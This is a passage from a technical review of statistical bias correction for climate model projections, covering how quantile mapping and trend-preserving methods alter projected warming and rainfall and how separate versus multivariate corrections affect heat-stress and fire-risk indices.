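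The historical test did not reveal these problems. Two alternatives that distort trends less, detrended quantile mapping and quantile delta mapping, passed it at the same rate as ordinary quantile mapping, but their largest projected increases by the 2080s were 241 and 138 percent, respectively. Up to 2005, the trends in the models were small compared with natural variability, so multiplying them by the wrong factor did little harm to a method's score.

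### Temperature in China and Europe

In China, the correction worked in the other direction. In *Bias correction of temperature and precipitation over China for RCM simulations*, Tong, Gao and colleagues (2020) used a regional model with a 25-kilometre grid, driven by five global models under a moderate emissions scenario. They fitted quantile mapping to 1981–2000 and tested it on 2001–2015, where it reduced the average temperature bias in each large river basin to nearly zero.

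The uncorrected simulations project an average winter warming of 2.6 degrees over China by the end of the century, and the corrected ones project 0.3 degrees less. Correction reduced the warming in all five simulations, with the largest reduction, 0.6 degrees, in the one driven by the HadGEM2-ES global model. It also removed much of the strong warming over the Tibetan Plateau. By the formula, such a reduction suggests that the simulated winter temperatures vary too widely.

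In summer, the correction barely changed the national average warming, from 2.3 to about 2.2 degrees, but it changed how the warming was distributed. The correlation between the corrected and uncorrected maps was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The correction added 0.4 degrees of warming in the southeastern basins and removed 0.4 degrees in the Haihe basin around Beijing. It also raised the projected increase in winter precipitation from 19 to 32 percent, but the summer increase only from 3 to 4 percent.

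Gobiet, Suklitsch and Heinrich (2015), in *The effect of empirical-statistical correction of intensity-dependent model errors*, corrected 15 regional simulations for Europe. The correction reduced the average summer warming projected for 2070–2099 by more than half a degree in parts of southeastern Europe, France and the Iberian Peninsula, and increased it by more than half a degree in parts of Scandinavia. These changes are about 15 percent of the uncorrected warming.

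Gobiet and colleagues ask what would have to be true for the altered trend to be the right one. Suppose the model's error depends on the simulated temperature y, so that

error = b + s × y

A slope s of 0.1 means that the model overshoots by an extra tenth of a degree for each additional degree it simulates. The true temperature is the simulated temperature y minus the error, s × y + b, which gives (1 − s) × y − b. A simulated change Δ therefore corresponds to a true change of (1 − s) × Δ. The observed spread is also 1 − s times the simulated spread, so 1 − s equals σ_obs/σ_mod, the factor by which quantile mapping scales the trend. In this case, quantile mapping corrects the trend exactly.

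This holds only if the slope that the table learns from warm and cool days in the past also applies to a warmer climate. If it does, a model with a slope of 0.1 exaggerates warming by 11 percent, and one with a slope of −0.1 understates it by 9 percent. Most of the 15 simulations had slopes of about that size. Two were extreme, with slopes reaching 0.5 in one and −0.7 in the other, depending on the region and month. At those slopes, the correction would halve the first model's warming and multiply the second's by 1.7. Gobiet and colleagues leave open whether the errors are stable enough for the slope to carry over.

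### A comparison with trends that happened

Maurer and Pierce tested whether quantile mapping brings modeled precipitation trends closer to the observed trends or moves them further away. They used 11 atmospheric models run with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, which ties the models' natural variability more closely to the real sequence of events. They fitted the mapping to daily precipitation over the contiguous United States in 1979–1993, applied it to 1994–2005, and compared the change between the two periods with the observed change.

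In some regions the correction altered a single model's change by as much as the change itself. These regions differed between models, so the correction usually altered the median change across the 11 models much less. In the southern part of the West Coast, however, it raised the median winter change by at least 0.4 millimetres a day, compared with an observed change of 0.5 to 1 millimetres a day.

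| Share of grid cells where 75 percent of models agree | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Correction brought the change closer to the observed one | 26.2% | 4.5% |
| Correction moved it further away | 4.3% | 13.0% |

The winter gains were mostly in the northeast and many of the summer losses in the southwest. Maurer and Pierce conclude that when many models are used, neither keeping the model's trend nor letting the correction alter it has a clear advantage. They also found that errors in a model's variance appeared unrelated to errors in its trend, which counts against the condition in Gobiet and colleagues' argument that models that vary too much should also change too much. This evidence is weak, though, because natural variability makes up much of any change in rainfall over periods of 15 and 12 years. Maurer and Pierce limit their findings to seasonal averages and the next few decades.

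Averaging over models reduces the effect of quantile mapping on projected trends only when the models' variances are wrong in different directions. Quantile mapping raised the median change in all three models over Canada and reduced winter warming in all five simulations over China. Pierce and colleagues examined the United States with 21 global models and a high-emission scenario, comparing 2070–2099 with 1976–2005. Averaged over the models, quantile mapping exaggerated the warming in the Rocky Mountains in January and reduced it there in July. For individual models, the typical alteration reached 2 degrees in some places. For precipitation, it was about 25 percentage points in parts of the Northwest in January and more than 60 in July in the dry region between California and the Great Basin, where a small change in rainfall is a large percentage change.

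### Values beyond the record

The rule chosen for days hotter than any in the table also affects the trend. If the ten summer days warm by 8 degrees, six of them exceed 24 degrees, the table's upper limit. If the rule adds the table's last correction, 5 degrees, to each of those six days, the corrected warming is 11.2 degrees, or 1.4 times the model's figure. For a warming of 2 degrees, the factor was 1.5. Above the table's limit, each extra degree in the model adds only one degree to the result, so the amplification weakens as more days exceed that limit.

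Gobiet and colleagues also use this rule, and note that a constant error at high temperatures may often be more realistic than one that keeps growing. A simpler rule sets every value above the table's range to the highest observed value. The hottest of the ten days then stays at 29 degrees however much the model warms, so the trend in the extreme disappears.

*Statistical Downscaling of Daily Precipitation from ERA5 Atmospheric Fields to IMERG* (2026) corrects West African rainfall predictions and sets those above the 99th percentile to the observed 99th percentile. In cross-validation, extending the correction with a constant ratio scored worse on every measure than the chosen design. The cross-validation used seasons from the recent past, so it did not test the rules in a climate where such values become common. *An improved empirical quantile mapping approach for bias correction of extreme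 values* proposes an extrapolation for that case, which keeps the model's ranking of future extremes and, by construction, does not exaggerate them.

Quantile mapping can create a trend by itself when it switches from its table of corrections to the rule it uses for values outside the table. In *Robust handling of extremes in quantile mapping*, Berg, Bosshard and colleagues (2024) corrected 67 simulations of Scandinavia and examined rainfall on the wettest day of each year, averaged over the region and all the simulations. The correction brought this rainfall close to the observations in 1971–2000, the years used for fitting, but had almost no effect before or after, so the corrected series jumped at both ends of the period. Measuring climate change against 1971–2000 would therefore overstate the increase by almost 3 millimetres a day, about twice the change that the uncorrected models project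 for the middle of the century.

The jump was not visible at individual locations, because rainfall on the wettest day of the year varies too much there for it to stand out. Berg and colleagues attribute the jump to the method's two parts, the table and the extrapolation rule. The table has an entry for every value in the fitting period, including the most extreme, so it can match each of them. In other years, the most extreme values are likely to fall outside the table, where the method uses the extrapolation rule instead.

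The jump remained when Berg and colleagues fitted a more robust line to the top 5 percent of the data. The jump shrank when they also dropped the highest values from the fit, so that the extrapolation rule handled the extremes in every period, including 1971–2000. Dropping the top 5 percent made the yearly totals too dry, since the heaviest days supply much of the rain. Dropping only 1 percent worked about as well for the extremes and kept the totals closer to the observations. In both versions, yearly rainfall increased more slowly than in the uncorrected models.

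## Should a correction preserve the model's trend?

For the ten summer days, plain quantile mapping turned 2 degrees of projected warming into about 3. Many climate scientists regard this as a flaw and have designed trend-preserving corrections, which match the model's past to the observations but keep the change the model projects. The simplest adds the same constant to every day, past and future, but leaves the spread uncorrected. Cannon and colleagues compare plain quantile mapping with two trend-preserving methods that also correct the spread.

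### Detrended quantile mapping

Detrended quantile mapping takes the model's average change out of the future data, applies the usual table and puts the change back. For temperature, the formula is

x′ = F_obs⁻¹(F_mod(x − Δ)) + Δ

where Δ is the change in the model's mean, and F_mod and F_obs still describe the past. Rainfall cannot fall below zero, so Cannon and colleagues treat its change as a ratio. They divide by r, the model's future mean over its past mean, and multiply by r at the end:

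x′ = F_obs⁻¹(F_mod(x / r)) × r

If all ten summer days warm by 2 degrees, subtracting the warming turns a future day of 22 into 20, the table maps 20 to 23, and adding the warming back gives 25. Plain quantile mapping would have given 26. The hottest future day, at 26, is beyond the end of the table, but subtracting the warming brings it to 24, the table's last entry. Detrending therefore reduces the need for a rule for values outside the table.

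The method is designed to preserve only the average change. Suppose the model warms the six coolest days by 1 degree each and the other four by 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees, so that the average warming is still 2. The second-hottest day rises from 22 to 26 degrees. Detrending lowers it to 24, the table raises it to 29, and restoring the trend gives 31. The second-hottest observed day was 26, so the corrected data warm by 5 degrees at this rank, where the model projected 4. The sixth-coolest day, which the model warms by 1 degree, does not warm at all after correction. The corrected average rises by 1.8 degrees, but it would have risen by exactly 2 if the table were a straight line.

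### Quantile delta mapping

Quantile delta mapping uses the change at each rank instead of the change in the mean. Cannon and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated rainfall value of 36.5 in 2065.

1. Rank the value among the model's future values, here those of 2041–2070. It is the 99th percentile.
2. Look up the 99th percentile of the model's past, 1971–2000. It is 28.5.
3. Divide the future value by the past one. The result, 36.5 / 28.5 = 1.28, means that the model projects a 28 percent increase at this rank.
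4. Look up the 99th percentile of the observations for 1971–2000. It is 22.6.
5. Multiply 22.6 by 1.28. The corrected value is 28.9.

In symbols, with F_fut for the cumulative distribution function of the model's future,

p = F_fut(x)

x′ = F_obs⁻¹(p) × x / F_mod⁻¹(p)

The same calculation can start from the model's error. The model's 99th percentile in the past was 28.5 when it should have been 22.6, so the correction multiplies 36.5 by 22.6 / 28.5, or 0.79. For temperature, subtraction and addition replace the division and multiplication:

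x′ = F_obs⁻¹(p) + x − F_mod⁻¹(p)

In the example with uneven warming, the second-hottest future day becomes 26 + 4 = 30, and the sixth-coolest becomes 20 + 1 = 21. Each rank keeps the change the model projected for it, so the average over all the ranks does too.

When the method works with ratios, it does not preserve the change in the average. Suppose the model has two rainy days, with 5 and 20 millimetres in the past and 5 and 30 in the future. Its total rises by 40 percent, from 25 to 35. If the observed days had 10 and 20 millimetres, the corrected future days have 10 and 30, and the total rises by 33 percent, from 30 to 40. The correction preserves the ratio for each day, but the total grows less because the light day, which does not change, makes up a larger share of the rain in the observations than in the model.

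*Evaluating skills and issues of quantile-based bias adjustment for climate change scenarios* (Lehner, Nadeem and Formayer, 2023) adds a final step that Pierce and colleagues had also proposed. It multiplies all the corrected future values by one number so that the average changes by the same percentage as in the model. In the two-day example that number is 1.05, which makes the total rise by 40 percent but raises the increase on the heavy day from 50 to 57.5 percent. A user therefore has to choose between keeping the change in the average and keeping the change at each rank. Lehner and colleagues tested the methods on Austrian rainfall records that they had made artificially too dry, with a drying trend. Plain quantile mapping distorted the change in yearly rainfall by 3.3 percent on average, and quantile delta mapping by 1.9 percent. With the final step, the distortion was almost zero.

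Cannon and colleagues compared the raw and corrected changes up to 2071–2100 in three global models over Canada, using five yearly statistics. Over all five, the two trend-preserving methods stayed much closer to the raw models than plain quantile mapping, and quantile delta mapping was slightly closer than detrended quantile mapping. For total yearly precipitation, however, quantile delta mapping was the furthest of the three methods from the raw change in MIROC5 and CanESM2 and the closest in CCSM4.

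Quantile delta mapping is still a standard benchmark. *Guiding future global temperature distributions with simulations and observations* (2026) compares it with a new way of steering a climate emulator, a fast substitute for a full climate model. The paper also uses another benchmark, which corrects the average and the daily variability and takes its long-term trend from the average of many climate models.

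### Bias fixed by value or by rank

Lehner and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to what each treats as constant. Plain quantile mapping treats the bias as constant for a given value, so a model that is 4 degrees too cool on 22-degree days now would still be 4 degrees too cool on 22-degree days in 2080. Quantile delta mapping treats it as constant for a given rank, so a model that is 4 degrees too cool on the second-hottest day in ten would have the same bias at that rank in 2080, whatever the temperature.

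They give an example with three summer temperatures at one place.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed past | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Model past | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Model future | 25 | 35 | 36 |
| Future after plain quantile mapping | 22.5 | 33 | 34 |
| Future after quantile delta mapping | 25 | 30 | 34 |

The model's past temperatures are right at the low end, 5 degrees too warm in the middle and 2 degrees too warm at the top. The future day of 35 degrees is hotter than anything in the model's past, so plain quantile mapping gives it the correction for the hottest past day and subtracts 2 degrees, which leaves 33. Quantile delta mapping corrects the day by its rank among the future days, which is the middle, so it subtracts 5 degrees and leaves 30. Lehner and colleagues consider the 30-degree result more plausible, because it removes the warm bias from the part of the distribution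 where the model had it. The two corrected futures average 29.8 and 29.7 degrees, so comparing average trends would not reveal how much the methods disagree about individual days.

Detrended quantile mapping lies between these two. It bases the correction on how far a day is from the average, so a day 4 degrees warmer than the model's average summer day gets the same correction in every climate.

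The case for correcting bias by rank is that a model's errors depend on the weather. Cold winter days in Austria usually have high pressure, clear skies, little wind and a moderate flow of air from the northeast. In a warmer climate the same weather will produce higher temperatures, but those days will still rank among the coldest of the winter. If the model's error comes from how it simulates this weather, days of the same rank will have the same error. The argument holds only if the frequency of each kind of weather changes little. If clear, calm winter days became rare, the coldest days would have some other weather, for which the model's error might be different.

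This disagreement has also made the terminology confusing. Lehner and colleagues point out that some papers attribute the stationary-bias assumption to plain quantile mapping and others to the trend-preserving methods. Both can be right, because a bias that is constant at each value is not constant on average when the values shift. For the ten summer days, plain quantile mapping adds 1.5 degrees on average in the past and 2.55 degrees after 2 degrees of warming. Accepting the larger correction means accepting that the model's average bias will grow.

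### The dispute

Hempel, Frieler and colleagues (2013), in *A trend-preserving bias correction*, make the practical case for preserving the model's trend. They prepared climate data for ISI-MIP, a project that estimates how different levels of global warming would affect crops, water supplies, ecosystems, health and infrastructure. They could supply corrected temperatures only for land, but the level of global warming is calculated from the uncorrected model output, including the oceans. If a correction reduced the warming over land by half a degree, the harvests the project reported for 3 degrees of global warming would be those of a cooler world.

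A correction that alters the warming changes the model's climate sensitivity, meaning how much the model warms for a given increase in greenhouse gases. Hempel and colleagues also argue that their 40 years of observations, from 1960 to 1999, cannot justify such a change. For rainfall, they preserve the percentage change, so the change in rainfall per degree of warming at each place also stays as the model simulated it. They grant that some applications may need a different trend, but say that modifying it adds an uncertainty they wanted to keep out of the project.

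Gobiet and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a model whose error grows with temperature exaggerates warming. A trend-preserving correction keeps that exaggeration. In summer in eastern Europe, the error of their 15 simulations grows by an average of 0.13 degrees for each one-degree rise in temperature. The raw simulations project 3.52 degrees of warming there by 2070–2099. Quantile mapping reduces this to 3.07 degrees, and a simple formula that uses only the slope of the error gives 3.00.

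Gobiet and colleagues also expect errors of this kind to make models disagree more than they should, since some models exaggerate the warming and others understate it. Quantile mapping reduced the variance of the projected warming among the simulations by about 12 percent on average, but in winter at the end of the century it often increased the variance, which the researchers could not fully explain. The agreement between quantile mapping and the formula is good evidence about why quantile mapping changes the trend, but weak evidence that the new trend is better, because both assume that the model's past errors will persist.

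Maraun and colleagues write that no correction should alter a trend the model simulates credibly, but that the biases of climate models often depend on the state of the climate, which makes the raw trend suspect. They argue that purely statistical arguments cannot settle whether a given trend is credible. For example, at a place where 25 degrees now means a rare sunny day, it may mean an overcast, rainy day in a warmer climate, and plain quantile mapping would give that rainy day a correction learned from sunny ones. More generally, day-to-day differences arise mostly as different air masses pass over a place, while a warming trend changes the air masses themselves. Altering the trend therefore makes sense only if the errors on the two time scales have a common cause.

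A correction that changes the model's trend may sometimes have a physical justification. Models whose soils are unrealistically dry in summer tend to overstate the increase in summer temperature, and the same dry soils can make the bias vary with the day's temperature. But temperature is only a proxy for the cause, and Maraun and colleagues mention a proposal to let the correction depend directly on the model's soil moisture.

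Cannon and colleagues, who designed quantile delta mapping to preserve the model's trend, also make its use conditional on whether that trend is realistic. Regional models can change the trend of the global model that drives them because they better represent local winds, storms and the exchange of heat and moisture with the land. A correction table fitted to one variable in one grid cell lacks this information, so Cannon and colleagues aim only to keep statistical artefacts from distorting a believable trend. They think preserving the trend may be appropriate for rainfall totals over longer periods, because both models and observations show heavy rain increasing at about the rate at which warmer air holds more water vapour. They consider it questionable for extremes lasting less than a day.

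The choice also depends on what the data are for. Lehner and colleagues write that preserving the trend is the researcher's decision. Spuler and Wessel argue that users of bias adjustment should examine the value judgements implicit in a method as well as its technical assumptions.

### A storm track in the wrong place

Western Europe gets much of its winter rain from storms that cross the Atlantic along a path called the storm track. In one global model, FGOALS-g2, the track lies so far south that the wettest latitude is about 20 degrees from where it should be. Under a high-emissions scenario, the track moves north in the model by the end of the century. Maraun and colleagues corrected the model's rainfall by multiplying the simulated amount at each place by the ratio of the observed average to the simulated average. The corrected rainfall matched the observed winter average exactly and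 kept the model's projected percentage change at every place, but its zone of heaviest rain moved south over the century.

Made-up numbers for three latitudes, in millimetres a day, show how this can happen.

| Latitude | Model past | Model future | Change | Observed past | Corrected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55°N | 2 | 2 | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 45°N | 4 | 7 | +75% | 4 | 7 |
| 35°N | 8 | 6 | −25% | 2 | 1.5 |

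In the model, the heaviest rain moves north from 35°N to 45°N, but in the corrected data it moves south from 55°N to 45°N. The correction preserves the model's increase in rain at 45°N, which occurs because the model's storms arrive there from the south. The real storm track already lies north of 45°N, so a northward shift would take it further away.

Quantile delta mapping would have the same problem, because it also takes the change at each location from that location in the model. Lehner and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the trend can give implausible results when a model has large circulation errors.

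The same correction did preserve the northward shift in a better model, MPI-ESM-MR, whose storm track has only a small bias. Two other remedies address the misplaced circulation itself, and Maraun and colleagues criticize both. The first corrects the global model's fields before a regional model uses them, but individual storms still form in the wrong place and do not fit the corrected average state of the atmosphere. The second moves the simulated weather to its proper latitude, which separates it from the mountains, coastlines and sea temperatures that shaped it in the model.

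### Spring without the snow feedback

In California's Sierra Nevada, the model's temperature change is wrong at each individual location. As springs get warmer, snow melts earlier and exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and warms the air further. This snow–albedo feedback should make the mountains warm more than the neighboring Central Valley.

The global model GFDL-CM3 is too coarse to represent these mountains properly, and its projected warming for 2081–2100 varies smoothly across the region, with no extra warming at high elevations. Maraun and colleagues compared it with a regional model that has a 3-kilometre grid and takes its large-scale climate change from the same global model. The regional model projected the strongest warming in the mountains.

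A trend-preserving correction would reproduce the global model's smooth warming exactly. Plain quantile mapping changed the warming, but the changes were unrelated to elevation, because the ratio of spreads by which it multiplies the warming contains no information about how much snow a place has left to lose. Both methods reproduce the region's present spring temperatures, so the present climate cannot be used to choose between them. Maraun and colleagues claim that both versions of the global model's warming are highly implausible, but not that the regional model is correct.

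They suggest adding the missing physics through an emulator of the regional model. Researchers would use the regional model to refine the output of several global models, then fit a statistical relation between local warming and predictors such as elevation, distance from the sea and the large-scale pattern of warming. Applying this relation to other global models would add the extra warming in the mountains with far less computation than running the regional model each time. The credibility of the resulting trend would depend on how well the regional model simulates snow.

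## What does correcting each variable separately do to the relations between them?

The corrections described so far adjust one variable at one place. Many users of climate data need several variables together, because heat is more dangerous in humid air and precipitation falls as snow only on cold days. They usually correct each variable with its own table and then combine the results.

Take two days with temperatures of 30 and 24 degrees and relative humidities of 70 and 40 percent. Qiu, Im and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and indirect application of univariate and multivariate bias corrections on heat-stress*, use a simplified formula for the wet-bulb globe temperature, an index of heat stress:

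WBGT = 0.567 × T + 0.393 × e + 3.94

Suppose an index combines air temperature with vapour pressure, which rises with both temperature and relative humidity. If the hotter of two days is also the more humid, the index is 32.6 on that day and 22.2 on the other. If the hotter day is the drier one, the values are 27.6 and 25.7. The temperatures and relative humidities are the same in both cases, and only their pairing differs. Correcting the distribution of each variable perfectly therefore does not guarantee a correct index.

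### What an increasing map keeps

Because quantile mapping keeps values in order, a day that was the hottest and the third most humid in the simulation still is after each variable has gone through its own table. Statisticians describe this kind of relation with a copula, a function C that joins the separate distributions of two variables into their joint distribution:

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

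Here F(x, y) is the share of days with a temperature of at most x and a humidity of at most y, while F₁ and F₂ are the marginal distributions, the distributions of each variable alone. For continuous variables, the copula C depends only on ranks. Strictly increasing maps change F₁ and F₂ but not C, so quantile mapping gives each variable its observed distribution and keeps the model's copula, even if that copula is wrong. Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, also stays the same.

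The ordinary linear correlation can change, because it depends on the distances between values. Suppose two simulated variables are bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. If the observed variables have long upper tails, so that only their logarithms are bell-shaped, the maps are exponential curves and the new correlation is

ρ′ = (exp(ρ) − 1) / (exp(1) − 1)

After correction, a correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.71, and one of −0.8 becomes −0.32. The second relation looks much weaker, even though the correction did not change the ranks.

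Correcting variables separately can also produce physically impossible combinations. Say a model simulates an overcast day with a minimum of 10 degrees and a maximum of 12. Its nights are generally too cold, so the table for minimum temperature adds 3 degrees, and its afternoons are too warm, so the table for maximum temperature subtracts 1. The corrected day has a minimum of 13 and a maximum of 11. Similarly, the corrected dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense, can end up above the corrected air temperature, which in reality happens only in rare supersaturated air. Correcting the maximum and the difference between maximum and minimum keeps the minimum below the maximum, provided that the corrected difference stays positive.

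The argument about ranks holds only if each variable is corrected with one strictly increasing map, but most corrections use a separate table for each month or season. If the June table adds 3 degrees and the July table adds 1, a June day of 20 degrees becomes 23 and a July day of 21 becomes 22, which reverses their order. The correction therefore preserves the copula within each month but changes the copula of the whole summer.

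Days without rain are another exception. Removing a model's excess drizzle gives many days with different ranks the same value. If a model has too few wet days, some of its dry days must become wet, but they all have the value zero, so the table gives no way to choose among them. Some methods choose at random, which may put the new rain on days when the simulated air was dry.

Quantile delta mapping can also reverse which of two days is warmer, because it adds a different projected change at each rank. Suppose the values at two ranks are 15 and 20 degrees in the model's past, 15 and 16 in the observations, and 20 and 21 in the model's future. Adding the projected changes of 5 and 1 degrees to the observations gives 20 and 17, so the warmer simulated day becomes the cooler one.

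### Does separate correction destroy dependence?

In a review of 39 studies, *Effectiveness of Multivariate Bias Correction in Hydrology and Agriculture*, Shah, McGehee and Gutowski (2026) write that methods correcting one variable at a time "ignore and often destroy the physically meaningful dependence structure". In their synthetic example, temperature and precipitation have a correlation of −0.7 in the target data but show no visible relation after separate quantile mapping.

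Applying an increasing map to each variable cannot turn a strong relation into a shapeless cloud, so if the illustration uses ordinary quantile mapping, the cloud must already have been in the simulated data. The caption is more accurate than the text, since it describes quantile mapping as failing to reconstruct the dependence. Vrac and Thao (2020) likewise explain in *R2D2 v2.0* that separate corrections do not modify the model's dependence structure and so preserve its errors. Separate correction is therefore a reasonable choice for several variables when the model already simulates the relations between them well, which would not be true if it destroyed dependence.

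Shah and colleagues' claim is closer to the truth for data with many zeros. In *Towards More Realistic Climate Model Outputs*, Funk, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) corrected five variables at three-hour intervals in three river catchments in and around Bavaria. At that resolution, most intervals have no rain, and those on winter nights have no sunlight. They fitted the corrections to data from 1991–2010 and compared the results with observations from 2011–2020. Quantile delta mapping made the copula less realistic than in the raw model in 94 percent of the corrections in one catchment and 99 percent in another.

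A strictly increasing map would have left the copula unchanged, so the damage must come from the parts of the procedure that are not strictly increasing. The most likely one is the handling of zeros, because the software cuts off small amounts of rain and radiation. The step that restores the trend may also contribute.

### Two errors that cancel

A correction can make a hazard worse even if it preserves the ranks perfectly. Let the hazard be the sum of two bell-shaped variables, each with a variance of 1 in the observations, and let their correlation be 0.8. The variance of a sum of two variables with equal variance σ² and correlation ρ is

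2σ² × (1 + ρ)

which is 3.6 here. The 99th percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so it is 2.33 × √3.6 = 4.41.

A model's variables vary too much, each with a variance of 1.5, and are too weakly correlated, at 0.2. The variance of their sum is 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6, so the model also puts the 99th percentile at 4.41, and nobody who looks only at the hazard would notice either fault.

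Correcting each variable perfectly makes both variances 1 but leaves the correlation at 0.2. The variance of the sum drops to 2.4 and its 99th percentile to 3.60. A value of 4.41, which in reality occurs on one day in 100, occurs on about one in 450 in the corrected output.

The effect depends on how the hazard combines the variables. The table gives the 99th percentile for the sum and for two other hazards, calculated from the same model and correction.

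| Hazard | Observed | Raw model | After separate correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 4.41 | 4.41 | 3.60 |
| X − Y | 1.47 | 3.60 | 2.94 |
| X + 0.1 × Y | 2.52 | 2.92 | 2.38 |

For the difference, which might represent hot and dry conditions, the model's two faults add up instead of cancelling. The correction helps by removing one of them, but the result is still twice the observed value. The third hazard depends almost entirely on one variable, so correcting the variables separately is almost enough.

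### Heat stress and fire risk

Zscheischler, Fischer and Lange (2019), in *The effect of univariate bias adjustment on multivariate hazard estimates*, looked for this effect across the globe. They used daily temperature and relative humidity from 29 global climate model simulations of 1981–1995, taking only the hottest month at each grid point, about 450 days. They corrected the two variables separately by quantile mapping, with ERA-Interim as the reference. ERA-Interim is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

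Two indices were computed from the corrected values. Wet-bulb globe temperature depends about equally on temperature and humidity. The Chandler Burning Index measures fire risk, which increases in hot, dry weather, but the index depends far more on humidity than on temperature.

Zscheischler and colleagues tested the correction on the same years they used to fit it. In those years, quantile mapping corrects each variable almost perfectly, so any error left in an index comes mainly from the relation between the variables. This makes the test suitable for their question, but it is a weak test of whether the correction will hold in the future.

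For heat stress, the share of grid points where the correction failed, averaged over the models, was:

| Part of the distribution | Correction increased the bias | Correction did not remove at least half of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | rare | 15% |
| 90th percentile | 15% | 27% |
| 95th percentile | 18% | 32% |

These shares differ between models, with standard deviations of 6 to 12 percentage points. The correction still helped at most places, and in most cases it removed most of the bias in fire risk.

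As in the worked example, the failures mostly occur where the model's temperature bias is small to begin with and its correlation between temperature and humidity is wrong. Many are minor. When Zscheischler and colleagues kept only the grid points with a heat-stress bias above 1 degree before or after correction, the share of failures fell by about half. The correction increased the bias at the 90th percentile in a large fraction of the models in regions including Australia, the Sahel, and parts of sub-Saharan Africa and South America.

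At one grid point in central Africa, days of extreme heat stress are humid in the reanalysis but have rather low humidity in one French model. Correcting each variable separately only partly reduces this difference, so someone studying the corrected data might conclude that heat alone drives dangerous days in that region.

Zscheischler and colleagues also tested how much correcting variables separately adds to the uncertainty of a projection. They took five runs of a single Canadian model that differ only in chance weather, treated each in turn as the observations, and corrected the other simulations to match. In the Amazon, eastern North America and Indonesia, the corrected simulations differed in their 90th percentile of heat stress ten times as much as chance weather alone would explain. Most of the extra difference disappeared with a method that also corrects the relation between the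 variables.

### Correcting the index itself

A simpler remedy is to compute the index from the raw simulation and apply quantile mapping to the result. In the example of the sum, this gives 4.41 by construction. Qiu and colleagues tried both methods on five regional simulations of South Korea, fitting the corrections to 1979–1996 and testing them on 1997–2014.

Correcting temperature and humidity separately with quantile delta mapping left median errors in heat stress of 0.38 to 1.23 degrees across the five models, even in the fitting years. In the southeast of the country, the bias became larger than in the raw simulations. Correcting the heat stress index directly gave errors about as small as those of the multivariate method MBCn, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.14 degrees. MBCn had less of an advantage over separate correction for apparent temperature, an index that depends mostly on temperature.

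In the test years, the errors grew for a different reason. The simulations warmed about half a degree more than the reanalysis between the two periods, which cancelled part of their cold bias, but the corrections still raised temperatures by the amount needed in the earlier years. MBCn's error rose to about 0.5 degrees.

Correcting an index directly requires a new table for each index and leaves the underlying temperature and humidity uncorrected, so it is of little use to someone who must feed six weather variables into a crop model.

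### MBCn, or quantile mapping in rotated directions

Alex Cannon, who also led the work on quantile delta mapping, published MBCn in 2018. It matches the whole joint distribution with the tool that already exists for single variables. Each day is a point in a space with one axis per variable. The method repeats three steps:

1. Rotate the simulated and the observed points by the same random angle, so that each new axis is a mixture of the original variables.
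2. Apply quantile mapping along each new axis.
3. Rotate the simulated points back.

In the example of the sum, a single rotation is enough. After separate correction, the model's variables have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. Rotating by 45 degrees gives one axis that is proportional to the sum and another that is proportional to the difference:

u = (x + y) / √2, v = (x − y) / √2

The variance along u is 1 + ρ, which is 1.2 in the model and 1.8 in the observations. The variance along v is 1 − ρ, which is 0.8 in the model and 0.2 in the observations. Quantile mapping therefore multiplies u by √(1.8 / 1.2) = 1.22 and v by √(0.2 / 0.8) = 0.5. After rotation back, the two variables each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so the 99th percentile of their sum returns to 4.41.

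Real weather data are not normally distributed, and one rotation corrects the distribution only along that rotation's axes. Repeating the steps with new random rotations brings the two sets of points together in every direction. The method stops when the energy distance, a measure of how far apart two joint distributions are, no longer shrinks.

For a future period, MBCn first applies quantile delta mapping to each variable and then reorders the values to follow the ranks of the rotated data. *Impact of bias nonstationarity on the performance of uni- and multivariate bias-adjusting* (Van de Velde, Demuzere and colleagues, 2022) notes that this reordering can remove some of the patterns in time, such as the tendency of wet days to follow wet days. The problem is common among multivariate methods. Correcting each variable separately mostly avoids it, since this does not change the variable's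 sequence of high and low ranks.

### Vine copulas

Funk and colleagues model the dependence between variables explicitly with a vine copula, which builds the joint distribution of many variables out of pairs. With three variables, it might link temperature to humidity, humidity to wind, and then temperature to wind among days with the same humidity. Each pair can have its own kind of relation, for example one that is strong only on extreme days.

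One multivariate correction ranks each day on several variables in sequence. It takes the rank of a day's temperature, then the rank of its humidity among simulated days with that temperature, and so on through the variables. It then finds the values with those ranks in the observed distribution. Dry days all have the same rainfall, so the method gives each a random rank within the range that dry days occupy. Finally, it adds the model's projected change to each variable.

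In the example of the sum, the model might produce a day with x = 1 and y = 0. When x is 1, the model's y averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.98, so this day's y is 0.2 standard deviations below average. The observed y averages 0.8 when x is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The method therefore keeps x at 1 and puts y 0.2 standard deviations below the observed average, at 0.68. If it had started with y instead, it would have produced x = 0.61 and y = 0. MBCn's rotation gives x = 0.86 and y = 0.36.

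All three results come from corrections that reproduce the observed joint distribution exactly, but they give different values for the same day. Comparing distributions cannot show which is right, because a free-running simulation has no observations paired with its individual days.

Funk and colleagues' vine method improved the copula in at least 93 percent of the corrections in each catchment, and MBCn in at least 88 percent. In the full joint distribution, which also reflects errors in the single variables, both methods had a smaller advantage over quantile delta mapping, which corrects each variable separately. At night in one catchment, three quarters of the corrections improved the study's distance measure by at least 0.39 with the vine method, 0.36 with MBCn and 0.30 with quantile delta mapping. None of the methods clearly improved the distribution of solar radiation, which had changed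 between the fitting and test periods.

*Spatiotemporally Consistent Multivariate Bias Correction for Climate Projections via Nested Vine Copulas* (Meier, Koch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to many places at once. The method removes the smooth seasonal and geographical pattern from each variable, then fits one vine copula per variable to link the places. Another vine copula joins these by linking the variables at a single reference location. The team fitted the method on data from 1980–2009 and tested it on data from 2010–2022, using five variables at 22 grid points in the Swiss canton of Vaud.

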